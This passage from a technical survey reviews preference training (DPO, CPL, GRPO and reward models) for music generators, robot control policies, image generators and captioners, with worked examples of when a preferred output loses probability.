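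Two results suggest that CLAP does detect real differences between clips. The Fréchet distance and the label divergence, which don't use CLAP, also improved during training. When Hung and colleagues used CLAP to pick the best of ten clips from the finished model, the label divergence fell from 1.15 to 1.08. But the Fréchet distance hardly changed, so CLAP seems to select for the right content rather than better sound.

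In *MR-FlowDPO*, Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a flow-matching music generator on pairs ranked by CLAP alone. CLAP similarity rose from 0.33 to 0.38, but the rhythm became less steady. They measured this by the variation in estimated tempo between parts of a clip, which rose from 7.77 to 8.40 beats per minute.

In *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found similar trade-offs with MusicGen-small, which generates audio tokens. They generated six clips per prompt, paired the two best with the two worst and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Only the judge that ranked the clips changed between runs. One judge, SongEval, predicts how musicians would rate a song, and another, Audiobox-Aesthetics, predicts audio quality. The third, Qwen3-Omni, is a general model that accepts audio input. It scored each clip on seven written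 criteria, such as melody, rhythm and fit to the prompt.

| Judge that ranked the clips | Change in CLAP | Change in SongEval | Change in Audiobox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | +0.013 | +0.051 | −0.187 |
| SongEval | +0.005 | +0.195 | −0.345 |
| Audiobox | −0.019 | −0.053 | +0.584 |
| Qwen3-Omni with criteria | +0.001 | +0.003 | +0.031 |

Using any one of the automatic scorers as the judge improved that scorer's own scores but worsened at least one of the others. Only the written criteria improved all three scores. Two other audio-language models gave the same pattern, but the gains were small. TangoFlux may well have similar side effects that its three measures would miss.

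### Preference training for music

Early preference training for music relied on a reward model, as in MusicRL, which used comparisons by real users. More recent work often trains directly on pairs ranked by automatic scorers. *DiffRhythm+*, a 2025 system for full-length songs, follows Tango 2 in using Diffusion-DPO. It chooses the better song with SongEval and Audiobox, or with Audiobox alone for instrumental music, which SongEval can't score.

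Ziv and colleagues tried to avoid one-sided pairs by requiring the preferred clip to score higher on every measure. They generated 16 clips for each of 20,000 prompts and scored them for fit to the text, production quality and musical consistency. The preferred clip's lead had to be in the top 5% of all differences on one score and at least the median difference on the other two. The consistency score comes from a network trained to recognize recurring patterns in music. They had to set an upper limit on it because silence and noise also received high values.

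They combined DPO with a second method, writing the preferred clip's scores into its prompt during training and requesting exceptionally high scores when generating. On their own test set, DPO alone raised production quality from 7.58 to 8.20, and adding the score prompts raised it to 8.26. The prompts mattered more for rhythm, where the variation in tempo fell from 7.77 to 7.30 with DPO alone and to 6.00 with both.

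Listeners in this study compared the trained models with the originals, which TangoFlux's listeners did not do. For the 400-million-parameter model, the share of comparisons won minus the share lost was 25 percentage points overall, with an uncertainty of 12. The same margin for a 1-billion-parameter model was 17 points overall and 43 on audio quality, but its fit to the text did not clearly improve. During training, the Fréchet distance from real music more than doubled for both models, so their music became less like the reference recordings even though listeners liked it better. Fine-tuning the smaller model on the preferred clips alone lowered its production quality and made its rhythm less steady, which again suggests that the gains came from the comparison.

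DPO does not always have such an effect on flow-matching models. When Wang and colleagues applied it to ACE-Step, a flow-matching generator with 3.5 billion parameters, scores changed little whichever judge had ranked the pairs, and CLAP similarity fell slightly even when that judge was CLAP. An online method that scores new clips at every update improved the same model much more. In a small test, listeners chose that method's music over the original model's in 36 of 52 comparisons, but they did not hear the versions trained with DPO. DPO's weak result could come from the denoising score, the fixed pairs or the settings, which the experiment does not separate. Measuring the model's error on the preferred clips would narrow this down by showing whether DPO had left that error almost unchanged or had raised it by similar amounts on both clips in each pair.

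## Tuning robot and control policies

Researchers trained simulated robots on human comparisons before the method became standard for text. A robot's actions, unlike a chatbot's, are often continuous quantities, such as the speed of a joint. Training that pushes a policy away from a rejected action can therefore move it past the preferred one.

### Comparing short clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran three processes side by side:

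1. The policy acts in a simulator, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
2. The system shows a person two clips of the policy's behavior, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better one, calls a tie or declines to compare them.
3. A reward model learns from all the choices so far and supplies the predicted reward.

The reward model uses the Bradley-Terry loss, and a clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards at each step. The system trains several reward models on different samples of people's choices and asks people to compare the clips on which the models disagree most. It also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, since they make some mistakes even when one clip is much better.

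On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to train a policy that did nearly as well as one trained on the task's true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the policy matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games but never got past the first level of Q*bert. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task without a ready-made reward function, from 900 comparisons that took the researchers less than an hour.

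When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the policy later learned behavior that the reward model scored highly but nobody wanted. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. TangoFlux's sound generator likewise did worse when it was trained on old pairs again. On Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks, training the reward model on comparisons worked much better than training it on total rewards, whose scale varied widely.

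### From regret to a loss on the policy

Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), the method of Hejna and colleagues, needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. It assumes that people judge a clip by regret, which measures how far behavior falls short of the best possible behavior, rather than by summed reward. Most people would prefer a clip in which a robot moves toward a goal to one in which it moves away, even if it reaches the goal in neither. Summed reward doesn't account for this preference when the goal carries the only reward, because both clips then have the same total. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes the regret model, which described human choices better than summed reward did in its tests.

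The first of the derivation's three steps is to express regret through the optimal advantage $A^*(s,a)$, which measures how good action $a$ is in state $s$ compared with acting optimally from there. A segment's regret is the negative of the discounted sum of its advantages. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer one segment to another is the sigmoid of the first segment's sum minus the second's.

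The next step assumes that the optimal policy keeps some randomness, because it maximizes reward plus a bonus for varied actions. The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. A known result for such policies links the advantage directly to the policy's probabilities:

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a|s)$$

The last step puts the policy in training in place of the unknown optimal policy. With $+$ for the preferred segment and $-$ for the rejected one, the loss is

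$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPL}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\sum_{+} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t) \;-\; \sum_{-} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big)$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and there is no discounting. The policy gives the two actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the two in the rejected segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. The margin is then $0.1 \times \log 4$, or 0.14, so the predicted chance of the recorded choice is 53%.

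Hejna and colleagues prove that this loss recovers the optimal policy given unlimited comparisons that follow the regret model and a flexible enough policy. They also show that DPO is a special case, where both segments are single actions from the same state and the policy has a reference model. A variant of CPL with a reference model extends DPO to many steps. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on this variant.

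### The factor on the rejected segment

With limited data, very different policies can have the same CPL loss. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, in which people compare only the first two and prefer each half the time. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has the same loss as one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, because the first two actions are equally likely in both. The second policy usually takes the third action, which nobody has compared. This is risky for a robot, since an unfamiliar action can lead to situations that the data does not cover.

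To prevent this, they multiply the rejected segment's score by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda} = -\log \sigma\Big(\sum_{+} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t) \;-\; \lambda\sum_{-} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big)$$

In the example, with $\alpha$ at 1 and $\lambda$ at 0.5, the loss is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second. Without $\lambda$, it is 0.69 for both. With $\lambda$, lowering the log-probabilities of both segments by the same amount raises the loss instead of leaving it unchanged.

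Like the multiplier in DPO-Shift, the factor $\lambda$ reduces the drag in the one-step condition. Hejna and colleagues prove only that $\lambda$ breaks ties in favor of higher probabilities for the recorded actions. A training step can still make the preferred segment less likely if $\lambda$ times the drag exceeds the lift.

### How well it worked

The main tests used six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button. For each task, Hejna and colleagues recorded 2,500 attempts by a mediocre policy and cut 64-step segments from them. Instead of asking people to compare segments, they generated preferences from each segment's regret, which they calculated using a fully trained expert policy's value estimates. The tests therefore show how well CPL learns from regret-based preferences, but not whether people have such preferences.

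With 10,000 comparisons and direct access to object positions, CPL beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks. The main competing method first fits a reward model, then applies reinforcement learning to the recorded data. With camera images instead of positions, the two methods performed about equally when each segment appeared in only one comparison, but CPL did better on four of the six tasks when every segment had been compared with every other. CPL had 2.1 million parameters and trained in 10.2 hours, while the competing method had 9.6 million and took 16.5 hours.

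Results with human preferences were mixed. These tests had only 100 or 500 human choices per dataset, so Hejna and colleagues first trained a model to predict the choices and used it to label many more pairs. CPL scored 109.1 on one dataset for a simulated hopping robot, against 88.6 for the two-stage method, but 48.3 against 71.6 on one for a walking robot. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the person who labeled the walking-robot dataset followed a set of rules rather than judging by regret.

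### Overshooting the preferred action

The MetaWorld policies output a mean action and add Gaussian noise of fixed variance. With such policies, a preference can easily make the preferred action less likely. Suppose an action is a single number, and the policy draws it from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. Up to a constant, the log-probability density of action $a$ is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(a-\mu)^2$. If a person prefers action 1 to action 2, and $\alpha$ is 1, the margin is

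$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\mu)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2-\mu)^2 = 1.5 - \mu$$

The margin grows only if $\mu$ falls. If $\mu$ starts at 0, one step of size 1 takes it to $-0.18$. The density falls from 0.242 to 0.198 at the preferred action and from 0.054 to 0.037 at the rejected action, so the policy now favors actions farther from both.

This restates the earlier two-parameter example, since at $\mu = 0$ the two log-densities have gradients of 1 and 2. Adding a reference model does not help, because it changes the margin by a constant and leaves the direction of the update the same. It also makes the first update larger, because the margin starts at 0 instead of 1.5.

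The preferred action loses density whenever it lies between the mean and the rejected action. In several dimensions, this happens when the preferred action is inside the ball whose diameter runs from the mean to the rejected action. Such a pair arises when both actions go further than the policy usually does and the person prefers the one that goes less far. If the rejected action were $-1$ instead of 2, the mean would rise toward the preferred action. But if this were the only pair, continued training would eventually move the mean past 1, because doing so would keep increasing the margin.

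Disagreement among annotators can stop the drift. If people chose action 1 over action 2 in 82% of comparisons, the mean would stay at 0, because a margin of 1.5 predicts that share.

One can also stop the drift by reducing the weight of the rejected action or by adding supervised training on the preferred action. Supervised training adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\eta}{2}(1-\mu)^2$, which pulls the mean toward 1 with a strength set by $\eta$. The table shows where the mean settles in each case:

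| Loss | Final mean | Change in log-density of preferred action |
|---|---|---|
| Preference loss alone | None: it keeps falling | Falls without limit |
| With $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0 | 0 |
| With $\lambda = 0.25$ | 0.67 | +0.44 |
| With supervised term, $\eta = 0.1$ | −0.35 | −0.42 |
| With supervised term, $\eta = 1$ | 0.69 | +0.45 |

Both remedies keep the mean from diverging, but they raise the density of the preferred action only when they are strong. For this pair, Hejna and colleagues' $\lambda$ of 0.5 is just enough to keep the preferred action from losing density. The supervised term must outweigh the preference loss's initial push of 0.18, so the mean initially rises only if $\eta$ is above 0.18.

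Whether the drift is a fault depends on what the person meant, which the comparison alone does not show. Someone who prefers 1 to 2 may think that 1 is right, or may want the smallest value possible, in which case a mean below 0 is an improvement.

### Vision-language-action models

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Some, such as OpenVLA, convert movements into tokens, so the probability of a movement can be computed exactly. Others, such as PI0 and PI0.5, produce a short sequence of continuous movements by flow matching, so preference training uses the denoising loss instead.

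Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, applied DPO to OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters. They treat a whole attempt at a task, called a trajectory, as one output. Its implicit reward is

$$r(\zeta) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|o_t,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t|o_t,q)}$$

where $o_t$ is the camera image at step $t$ and $q$ is the instruction. How the world responds to the robot's actions also affects a trajectory's probability, but it affects both copies of the policy equally and cancels. The sum is therefore the exact log-ratio for the trajectory.

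The policy attempts each task many times, and an automatic score ranks the attempts, so nobody compares them by hand. The score combines whether the attempt succeeded, the probability the policy assigns to it, and cost functions for each stage of the task. A language model writes these functions, which can penalize collisions or long detours, for example. Training then pairs the best attempts with the worst, and the cycle repeats with the updated policy.

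In 300 trials on a real robot, covering 30 tasks, the trained policy succeeded 50.3% of the time, compared with 32.3% for OpenVLA with ordinary fine-tuning and 39.3% for a version trained with DPO on single steps. The choice of pairs had a large effect in simulation. Choosing them by the full score gave a success rate of 43.1%, compared with 34.6% for pairing a random success with a random failure and 38.6% for a score that left out the policy's own probability. This component favors preferred trajectories that are already likely under the policy, much as LeanPO has a video model write its own preferred responses. A stricter penalty for collisions cut the collision rate on the real robot from 53% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues do not plot the probabilities of the preferred trajectories, so it is unclear whether these rose.

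A loss on whole trajectories can also penalize correct actions. If a robot grasps a cup properly and then drops it, the loss makes the proper grasp less likely along with the mistake. *STARE-VLA* (2025) divides trajectories into stages and concentrates the updates on the stages where the two attempts being compared differ most. DenseDPO does something similar for video by labeling each second of a clip.

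Even an exact token probability can be a poor guide to what a robot will do. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that token probabilities do not match errors in continuous movement. Suppose three tokens stand for movements of 10, 11 and 20 millimeters, and the first is preferred. The first token's log-probability falls equally whether its probability shifts to the second token or the third, but the robot behaves almost as before in one case and may miss the object in the other. The method therefore weights its updates to reflect the error in the movement. It learns from labels that mark single actions as desirable or undesirable instead of from pairs.

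### A robot policy that collapsed

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, measured the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected actions in a flow-matching policy on a real two-armed robot. An operator stops the robot when it makes a mistake. The robot rewinds to just before the mistake, and the operator restores the scene and guides the robot through the correct movement. The mistake becomes the rejected trajectory and the correction becomes the preferred one, both starting from the same point.

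The two trajectories soon diverge, so most states have an action from only one of them. For each state on the failed trajectory, Wu and colleagues construct a preferred movement that curves smoothly back to the corrected path. For states on the corrected path, they use the same action as both the preferred and the rejected one. The push toward the preferred action then cancels the push away from the rejected one, so only the other terms of the loss have an effect.

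With $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the implicit rewards, their loss combines three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\Big(-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\!\!\sum_{r \in \{r_w,\, r_l\}}\!\!\big[\log\sigma(r) + \log\sigma(-r)\big]\Big) + \lambda_2\, d_\theta(a_w)$$

The first term is the usual preference loss. The second is a regularizer that is lowest when both rewards are zero and grows as either moves away from zero. If the two rewards could move independently, the sum of the first two terms would be lowest at rewards of about $+0.76$ and $-0.76$, so the regularizer also limits how far training widens the margin. The third term is a supervised loss on the preferred action, where $d_\theta$ is the flow-matching error.

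They tested the terms on a task that involves packing cosmetics, after one round of training. The table gives success rates when objects started in familiar areas and in areas that the original training had not covered:

| Loss | Familiar areas | New areas |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 13% | 5% |
| DPO + supervised term | 87% | 70% |
| Supervised term alone | 90% | 75% |
| DPO + regularizer | 88% | 81% |
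| All three | 94% | 91% |

Under DPO alone, the preferred action's reward fell below zero and eventually to the order of $-100$, while the margin stayed positive. The policy denoised the operator's corrections worse than it had before training, and it almost always failed. Wu and colleagues describe the resulting movements as far from both the preferred and the rejected action. The Gaussian example shows the same pattern, with similar arithmetic, because its log-density is also a negative squared error.

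Adding the supervised term kept the preferred action's reward high, but the rejected action's reward fell without limit, and the policy still did slightly worse than with supervised training alone. An unlimited push on the rejected output can therefore damage the policy even when the preferred output stays likely. Adding the regularizer, which limits both rewards, raised the success rate in new areas from 70% to 91%.

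The regularizer alone does not guarantee that the preferred action becomes more likely. When training begins, both rewards are zero and the regularizer has no effect, so the first step is the same as DPO's. In the Gaussian example, with $\beta$ at 1 and a reference model whose mean is 0, the mean would still settle at about $-0.28$. The supervised term pulls the mean toward the preferred action from the start.

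After three rounds starting from PI0.5, the full method succeeded in 93% to 99% of trials on four tasks, including inserting a USB plug. A version that only imitated the operators' corrections reached 87% to 93%, six or seven points less on each task. The trajectory-wise loss from *GRAPE* reached 90% to 95%. Unlike single-step DPO, it did not collapse, but the published reward curves omit it, so they do not show whether its preferred actions became less likely.

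Other developers obtain pairs without an operator. *NeurRAFT* (2026) trains a motion planner for robot arms on pairs of paths that the planner generates itself, ranked by their clearance from obstacles.

### Capping the push on the rejected action

*PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases where the desired behavior is so rare under the original policy that it may never appear among the first attempts. In each round, the policy makes a few dozen attempts, and the user selects those closest to the goal. One branch of the policy trains on the selected attempts, and another on all successful attempts so far. Classifier-free guidance then exaggerates the difference between the two branches, as in Jiang and colleagues' method for images. This takes the policy beyond the selected attempts, and the next round starts from there.

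The goal here is to exceed the preferred example. If a user wants a robot to lift a cube higher, the best height is above any in the data. On a real arm, three rounds totaling 150 attempts raised the cube's maximum height from 10.7 to 19.8 centimeters. In a separate test, average completion time fell from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. Success rates mostly stayed above 90%, but in simulation, aggressive steering lowered them by 20% to 30%.

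Rho and colleagues compared this method with Diffusion-DPO, trained in rounds on new pairs. The plain version was unstable, because it could reduce its loss by raising the denoising error on rejected actions instead of improving on preferred ones. They therefore limited how much a rising error on rejected actions could count. Let $\Delta_w$ be the fall in the preferred action's error since the start of the round, and $\Delta_l$ the rise in the rejected action's error. The capped loss is

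$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_w + \min(\Delta_l, \kappa)]\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{SmoothL1}\big(\max(\Delta_l - \kappa,\, 0)\big)$$

averaged over samples, with $\kappa$ at 0.02 and $\lambda$, here the weight of a penalty, at 1. Once the rejected action's error has risen by 0.02, a further rise no longer improves the first term, and the second term penalizes it. SmoothL1 is a standard penalty that grows with the square of small excesses and in proportion to large ones.

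Their $\beta$ of 1, compared with thousands for image models, suggests why they needed a cap. With $\beta$ this low, DPO's weight on a pair falls from 0.5 to 0.12 only when the total change in error is a hundred times as large as the cap, which brings the margin to 2. Without the cap, almost nothing slows the push on the rejected action before then.

The cap also limits how much the error on preferred actions can rise. The rejected term can contribute at most 0.02, so the bracket is positive only if the preferred action's error has risen by less than 0.02. The loss starts each round at $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If it ends lower, the average bracket must be positive, so the average error on preferred actions cannot have risen by 0.02 or more. A preferred action's error can still rise slightly if the rejected action's error rises by more. Whether such a rise matters depends on the error's usual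 size, and the limit resets each round.

Rho and colleagues report that training became much more stable, but they introduced the cap together with other changes, such as averaging the policy's parameters over time, so its separate effect is unknown. The stabilized DPO policy moved toward the desired behavior in three simulated tasks, though consistently less than PrefPI did. But when the goal was a wider detour on the way to an object, a method with a reward model and reinforcement learning achieved a larger detour and a higher success rate than PrefPI, whose success rate fell to about 30%. The original policy's movements had hardly varied in that task. In a controlled test of lifting a bowl, a policy trained on more varied demonstrations reached about 24 centimeters with a success rate above 85%, compared with 20 centimeters and about 50% for a policy trained on less varied ones.

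## Training through a reward model

Developers can use a reward model's scores to choose training examples, to repair faulty outputs, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, instead of training a generator directly on human judgments. Monotonicity then depends on whether the reward model scores a preferred output higher and whether the generator produces that output more often as a result.

### Scores that filter and repair images

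Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, collected ratings and marks instead of comparisons. Three annotators rated each of about 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic from 1 to 5 on plausibility, fit to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality. They also clicked on places that looked wrong or contradicted the prompt, and marked the words in the prompt that the image didn't match.

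A network then learned to predict all of this. Its plausibility scores correlated at 0.69 with the annotators' ratings on test images, compared with 0.01 for PickScore. One reason may be that only about 10% of Pick-a-Pic's images are free of artifacts, so most of the choices PickScore learned from were between two flawed images.

Liang and colleagues used the scores to improve Muse, a generator that fills in image tokens. They had it produce eight images for each of 12,564 prompts and fine-tuned it on the best one if that image's score passed a threshold, much as Dai and colleagues did with SafeSora's scoring models. Six people compared the two models' images for 100 new prompts. They preferred the fine-tuned model's image 52% of the time and the original's 17%, and saw little difference in the rest. The annotated images came from Stable Diffusion models, so the scores also helped a different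 kind of generator.

The marks also make it possible to repair images. The network predicts which regions look implausible, Muse regenerates those regions several times, and the highest-scoring version replaces the original. This improves the image without changing the generator.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning can use poor samples as well as good ones, but it needs the probability of what the generator did. A diffusion model does not compute the probability of an image, so the solution is to treat each denoising step as a decision. The state is the prompt, the noise level and the current noisy image, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward is zero until the last step, when the reward model scores the finished image.

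Many diffusion samplers add a little random noise at every step. The next image then follows a Gaussian distribution around a mean $\mu_\theta$ that the network determines, and the log-probability of the step is exact:

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c) = -\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

Training makes each step more likely if it led to a high reward and less likely if it led to a low one. It uses the steps the model just took to generate the image, whereas Diffusion-DPO has to reconstruct a path from the finished image.

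*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used an aesthetic reward of this kind, a linear model fitted to 176,000 human ratings. In *PrefPaint*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues applied the approach to inpainting, which fills in missing parts of a picture. They removed parts of 17,000 images and had an inpainting version of Stable Diffusion complete each one three times. Experts scored the 51,000 results from 1 to 7, with most of the weight on the overall impression.

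The reward model converts an image into a list of features $z$ and takes a weighted sum of them. Because this last layer is linear, Liu, Zhu and colleagues could derive a limit on its error that holds with a chosen probability:

$$|\text{predicted reward} - \text{ideal reward}| \;\le\; C\,\|z\|_{V^{-1}}, \qquad V = Z^\top Z + \lambda I$$

Here $Z$ contains the features of the rated images, $\lambda$ is the strength of a regularizer, and $C$ is a constant. The norm is large for images whose features are unlike those of the rated images. The result assumes that the ideal reward is itself a weighted sum of the features, plus noise. Training multiplies each image's update by $e^{-0.05\|z\|_{V^{-1}}+0.7}$, which is 1.65 for an image with a norm of 4 and 1 for an image with a norm of 14.

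The reward model scored the trained generator's output above Runway's on 70% of prompts that asked it to extend an image beyond its borders, and on 72% of prompts with holes left by a change of viewpoint. For comparison, the best of three Runway attempts beat a single Runway attempt slightly more often than that. The weighting roughly halved the number of training iterations and raised the win rate from 69.6% to 71.3%.

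The reward model used to train the generator also judged its outputs, so these win rates partly measure how well the generator learned to score highly on that model. Most independent measures also improved, though a standard aesthetic score fell from 4.61 to 4.55. Liu, Zhu and colleagues report that a 10-user study supported the reward model's rankings.

### Captions and music

Models that produce tokens don't need this construction, because each token is already a decision with a known probability. In *Painting with Words*, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained captioners through a reward model, using automatic judgments instead of human ones. They generated several captions for an image, and a language model split each caption into small statements, such as "the car is red". Several vision-language models then checked every statement against the image.

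This gave two ways to rank captions, by accuracy (the share of statements that were correct) and by richness (the number of statements). Ye and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each kind of pair, with 200,000 pairs as the standard training size. They then trained the captioner with proximal policy optimization (PPO), using the accuracy score plus half the richness score as the reward. PPO uses a value network to predict the reward, so that updates depend on how much better or worse a caption scored than predicted. It also limits how far each batch of samples can change the captioner.

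Training with both rewards raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5's score from 24.5 to 34.5 on DeCapBench, the paper's benchmark for detailed captions. Training with the accuracy reward alone raised it only to 25.2. DeCapBench resembles the training signal because it also splits captions into statements and checks them. But the model's score also rose on mmHal-V, a separate test of hallucination, from 1.85 to 2.60.

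*MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin et al., 2024) used human comparisons on a much larger scale. Google offered its music generator MusicLM to the public through an app that played two 20-second clips for each prompt and let users award a trophy to one. The app gave no instructions on how to choose. Google collected 300,000 comparisons from users who had listened to both clips.

A reward model trained on the users' choices with the Bradley-Terry loss predicted 60% of held-out choices. That is low, but team members who judged 156 of the pairs also agreed with the users only 60% of the time. Removing the prompt from the reward model's input hardly changed its accuracy. Shortening the clips to between three and five seconds lowered accuracy to 56%, which suggests that users responded to how the music developed as well as to its sound quality.

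Cideron and colleagues trained one version of MusicLM on the user reward and another on two automatic rewards, for sound quality and fit to the prompt. They trained a third on the automatic rewards first and then the user reward. Experienced listeners compared clips for 101 prompts. Leaving out ties, they preferred the three versions to the original 74%, 83% and 87% of the time, respectively. The third version also beat each of the other two in more than 60% of comparisons that weren't ties, so the user reward added something that the automatic ones didn't capture.

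### Comparing samples within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which became popular for training language models to reason, replaces PPO's value network with a simple average. The generator produces a group of outputs for one prompt. Each output's advantage $A_i$ is its standardized reward within the group, as in Chen and colleagues' GPO, but GRPO applies it to the probabilities of the steps instead of to denoising errors:

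$$\max_\theta\; \text{average over } i,t \text{ of }\; \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is a step's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the sample. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, training stops pushing up the probability of a step from a good sample once the ratio reaches 1.2, and stops pushing down the probability of a step from a bad sample once the ratio falls to 0.8. If a step from a good sample becomes less likely, training still pushes its probability up. The DPO loss does not limit each output separately in this way.

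Flow-matching models pose a difficulty because their usual sampler is deterministic. After the initial noise, there is only one possible path, so there are no alternative steps to compare. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by adding randomness to every step:

$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big]\Delta t + \sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;\epsilon$$

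Here $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) down to 0, so $\Delta t$ is negative. The expression $x_t + (1-t)v_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise in the image. The sampler adds fresh noise $\epsilon$ and removes a matching amount of estimated noise. In theory, this leaves the distribution of images at every noise level unchanged.

Training also used 10 denoising steps per image instead of the usual 40, which made the images worse but still good enough to learn from. For counting tasks, the reward was 1 minus the relative error, so an image with four cats earned 0.67 if the prompt asked for three. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium improved from 63% to 95% on GenEval, and from 59% to 92% at rendering requested text. The GenEval test used new prompts, but it measured the same skill as the reward and used the same object detector. Four measures of image quality on unrelated prompts stayed about the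 same.

*Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that DanceGRPO makes the same conversion to random sampling. DanceGRPO's developers applied it to video as well as images. Both methods give every step of a path the same advantage, so a step that spoiled the image gets the same credit or blame as one that didn't. DiffusionNFT, also from 2025, doesn't need step probabilities. It adds noise back to the finished images and uses a flow-matching loss to move the model toward high-reward images and away from low-reward ones.

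By 2026, developers were using group-based training in production systems. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training Alibaba's image generator with an adapted form of GRPO and several reward models, each based on human judgments of a different quality, such as aesthetics or fit to the prompt. The developers chose where to apply classifier-free guidance so that the sampled images would be coherent enough for the reward models to score, while training would spend much less computation on optimizing the predictions made without a prompt.

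Other work tries to make sampling less wasteful. *OP-GRPO* (2026) reuses samples from earlier versions of the model and reweights them to correct for the mismatch. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method called FPO that estimates the probability ratio from flow-matching losses, the same substitute that Diffusion-DPO relies on.

### What happens to the preferred output

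The reward models for captions and music are trained on pairs, so the margin theorem applies to them under its usual conditions. Bareilles and colleagues describe the reward in RLHF as a linear function of an embedding. Training such a model can lower a preferred item's score, as in the earlier example with outputs $a$, $b$ and $c$.

An equal drop in reward for every output of a prompt is harmless because GRPO subtracts the group's average. But in that example, $c$, which nobody compared, ends up with a higher reward than the preferred output $a$. If all three outputs were equally likely at first and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best generator for these rewards would produce $a$ 24% of the time and $c$ 67%, so perfect optimization would make the error worse.

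Ratings avoid this problem if the features are fixed. With PrefPaint's linear layer, raising an image's rating by $\delta$ changes its own predicted reward by $\delta\, z^\top V^{-1} z$, which cannot be negative. Other images' predicted rewards may still rise by more.

The next stage does not train on the judged outputs. MusicRL's users heard clips from a different version of MusicLM than the one that was later trained, and the reinforcement learning used only written captions as data. Even with accurate rewards, a clip that won its comparison may become less likely. The optimal generator multiplies each output's probability by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, so an output becomes more likely only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z$, which is never below the average reward.

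Suppose a generator makes four clips equally often, with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and $\beta$ is 1. Then $\beta\log Z$ is 2.05, and only the last clip, whose reward is above that, becomes more likely. A user who heard the clips with rewards of 0 and 1 would probably choose the second, but its probability falls from 25% to 9%. The generator has still improved, because it now produces the best clip 64% of the time. DPO has the same ideal solution, so a fall in a preferred output's probability is not always a fault in DPO training either.

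### Do good new samples lose probability?

A narrower kind of monotonicity still matters during reinforcement learning, namely that an update should make the good samples in its own batch more likely. In text, updates sometimes fail to do this. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, gave small language models math problems and sampled eight responses to each. They kept the problems that had both correct and incorrect responses. For each one, they made a single GRPO update, always starting from the same model, and measured the log-probabilities of the correct responses.

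For many problems, the likelihood of correct responses rose very little, and for a significant share of problems with DeepSeek-1.5B, it fell. Deng and colleagues call this lazy likelihood displacement. To find the cause, they repeated the updates without penalizing incorrect responses. The likelihood of correct responses then rose much more, often several times as much.

The one-step condition explains why. With $g_i$ for the gradient of a correct response's log-probability, and ignoring the clipping and any difference in length, a small update changes that log-probability in proportion to

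$$w^+\sum_{k\ \text{correct}} g_i\cdot g_k \;-\; w^-\sum_{j\ \text{incorrect}} g_i\cdot g_j$$

Correct responses can raise each other's likelihood, but each incorrect response can lower it. If six of the eight responses are correct, $w^+$ is 0.58 and $w^-$ is 1.73, so each incorrect response gets three times the weight of a correct one. In the problems with the smallest gains, the incorrect responses were often nearly right, or had the right answer in the wrong format. They resembled the correct responses, just as preferred and rejected outputs resemble each other in DPO pairs that are prone to displacement.

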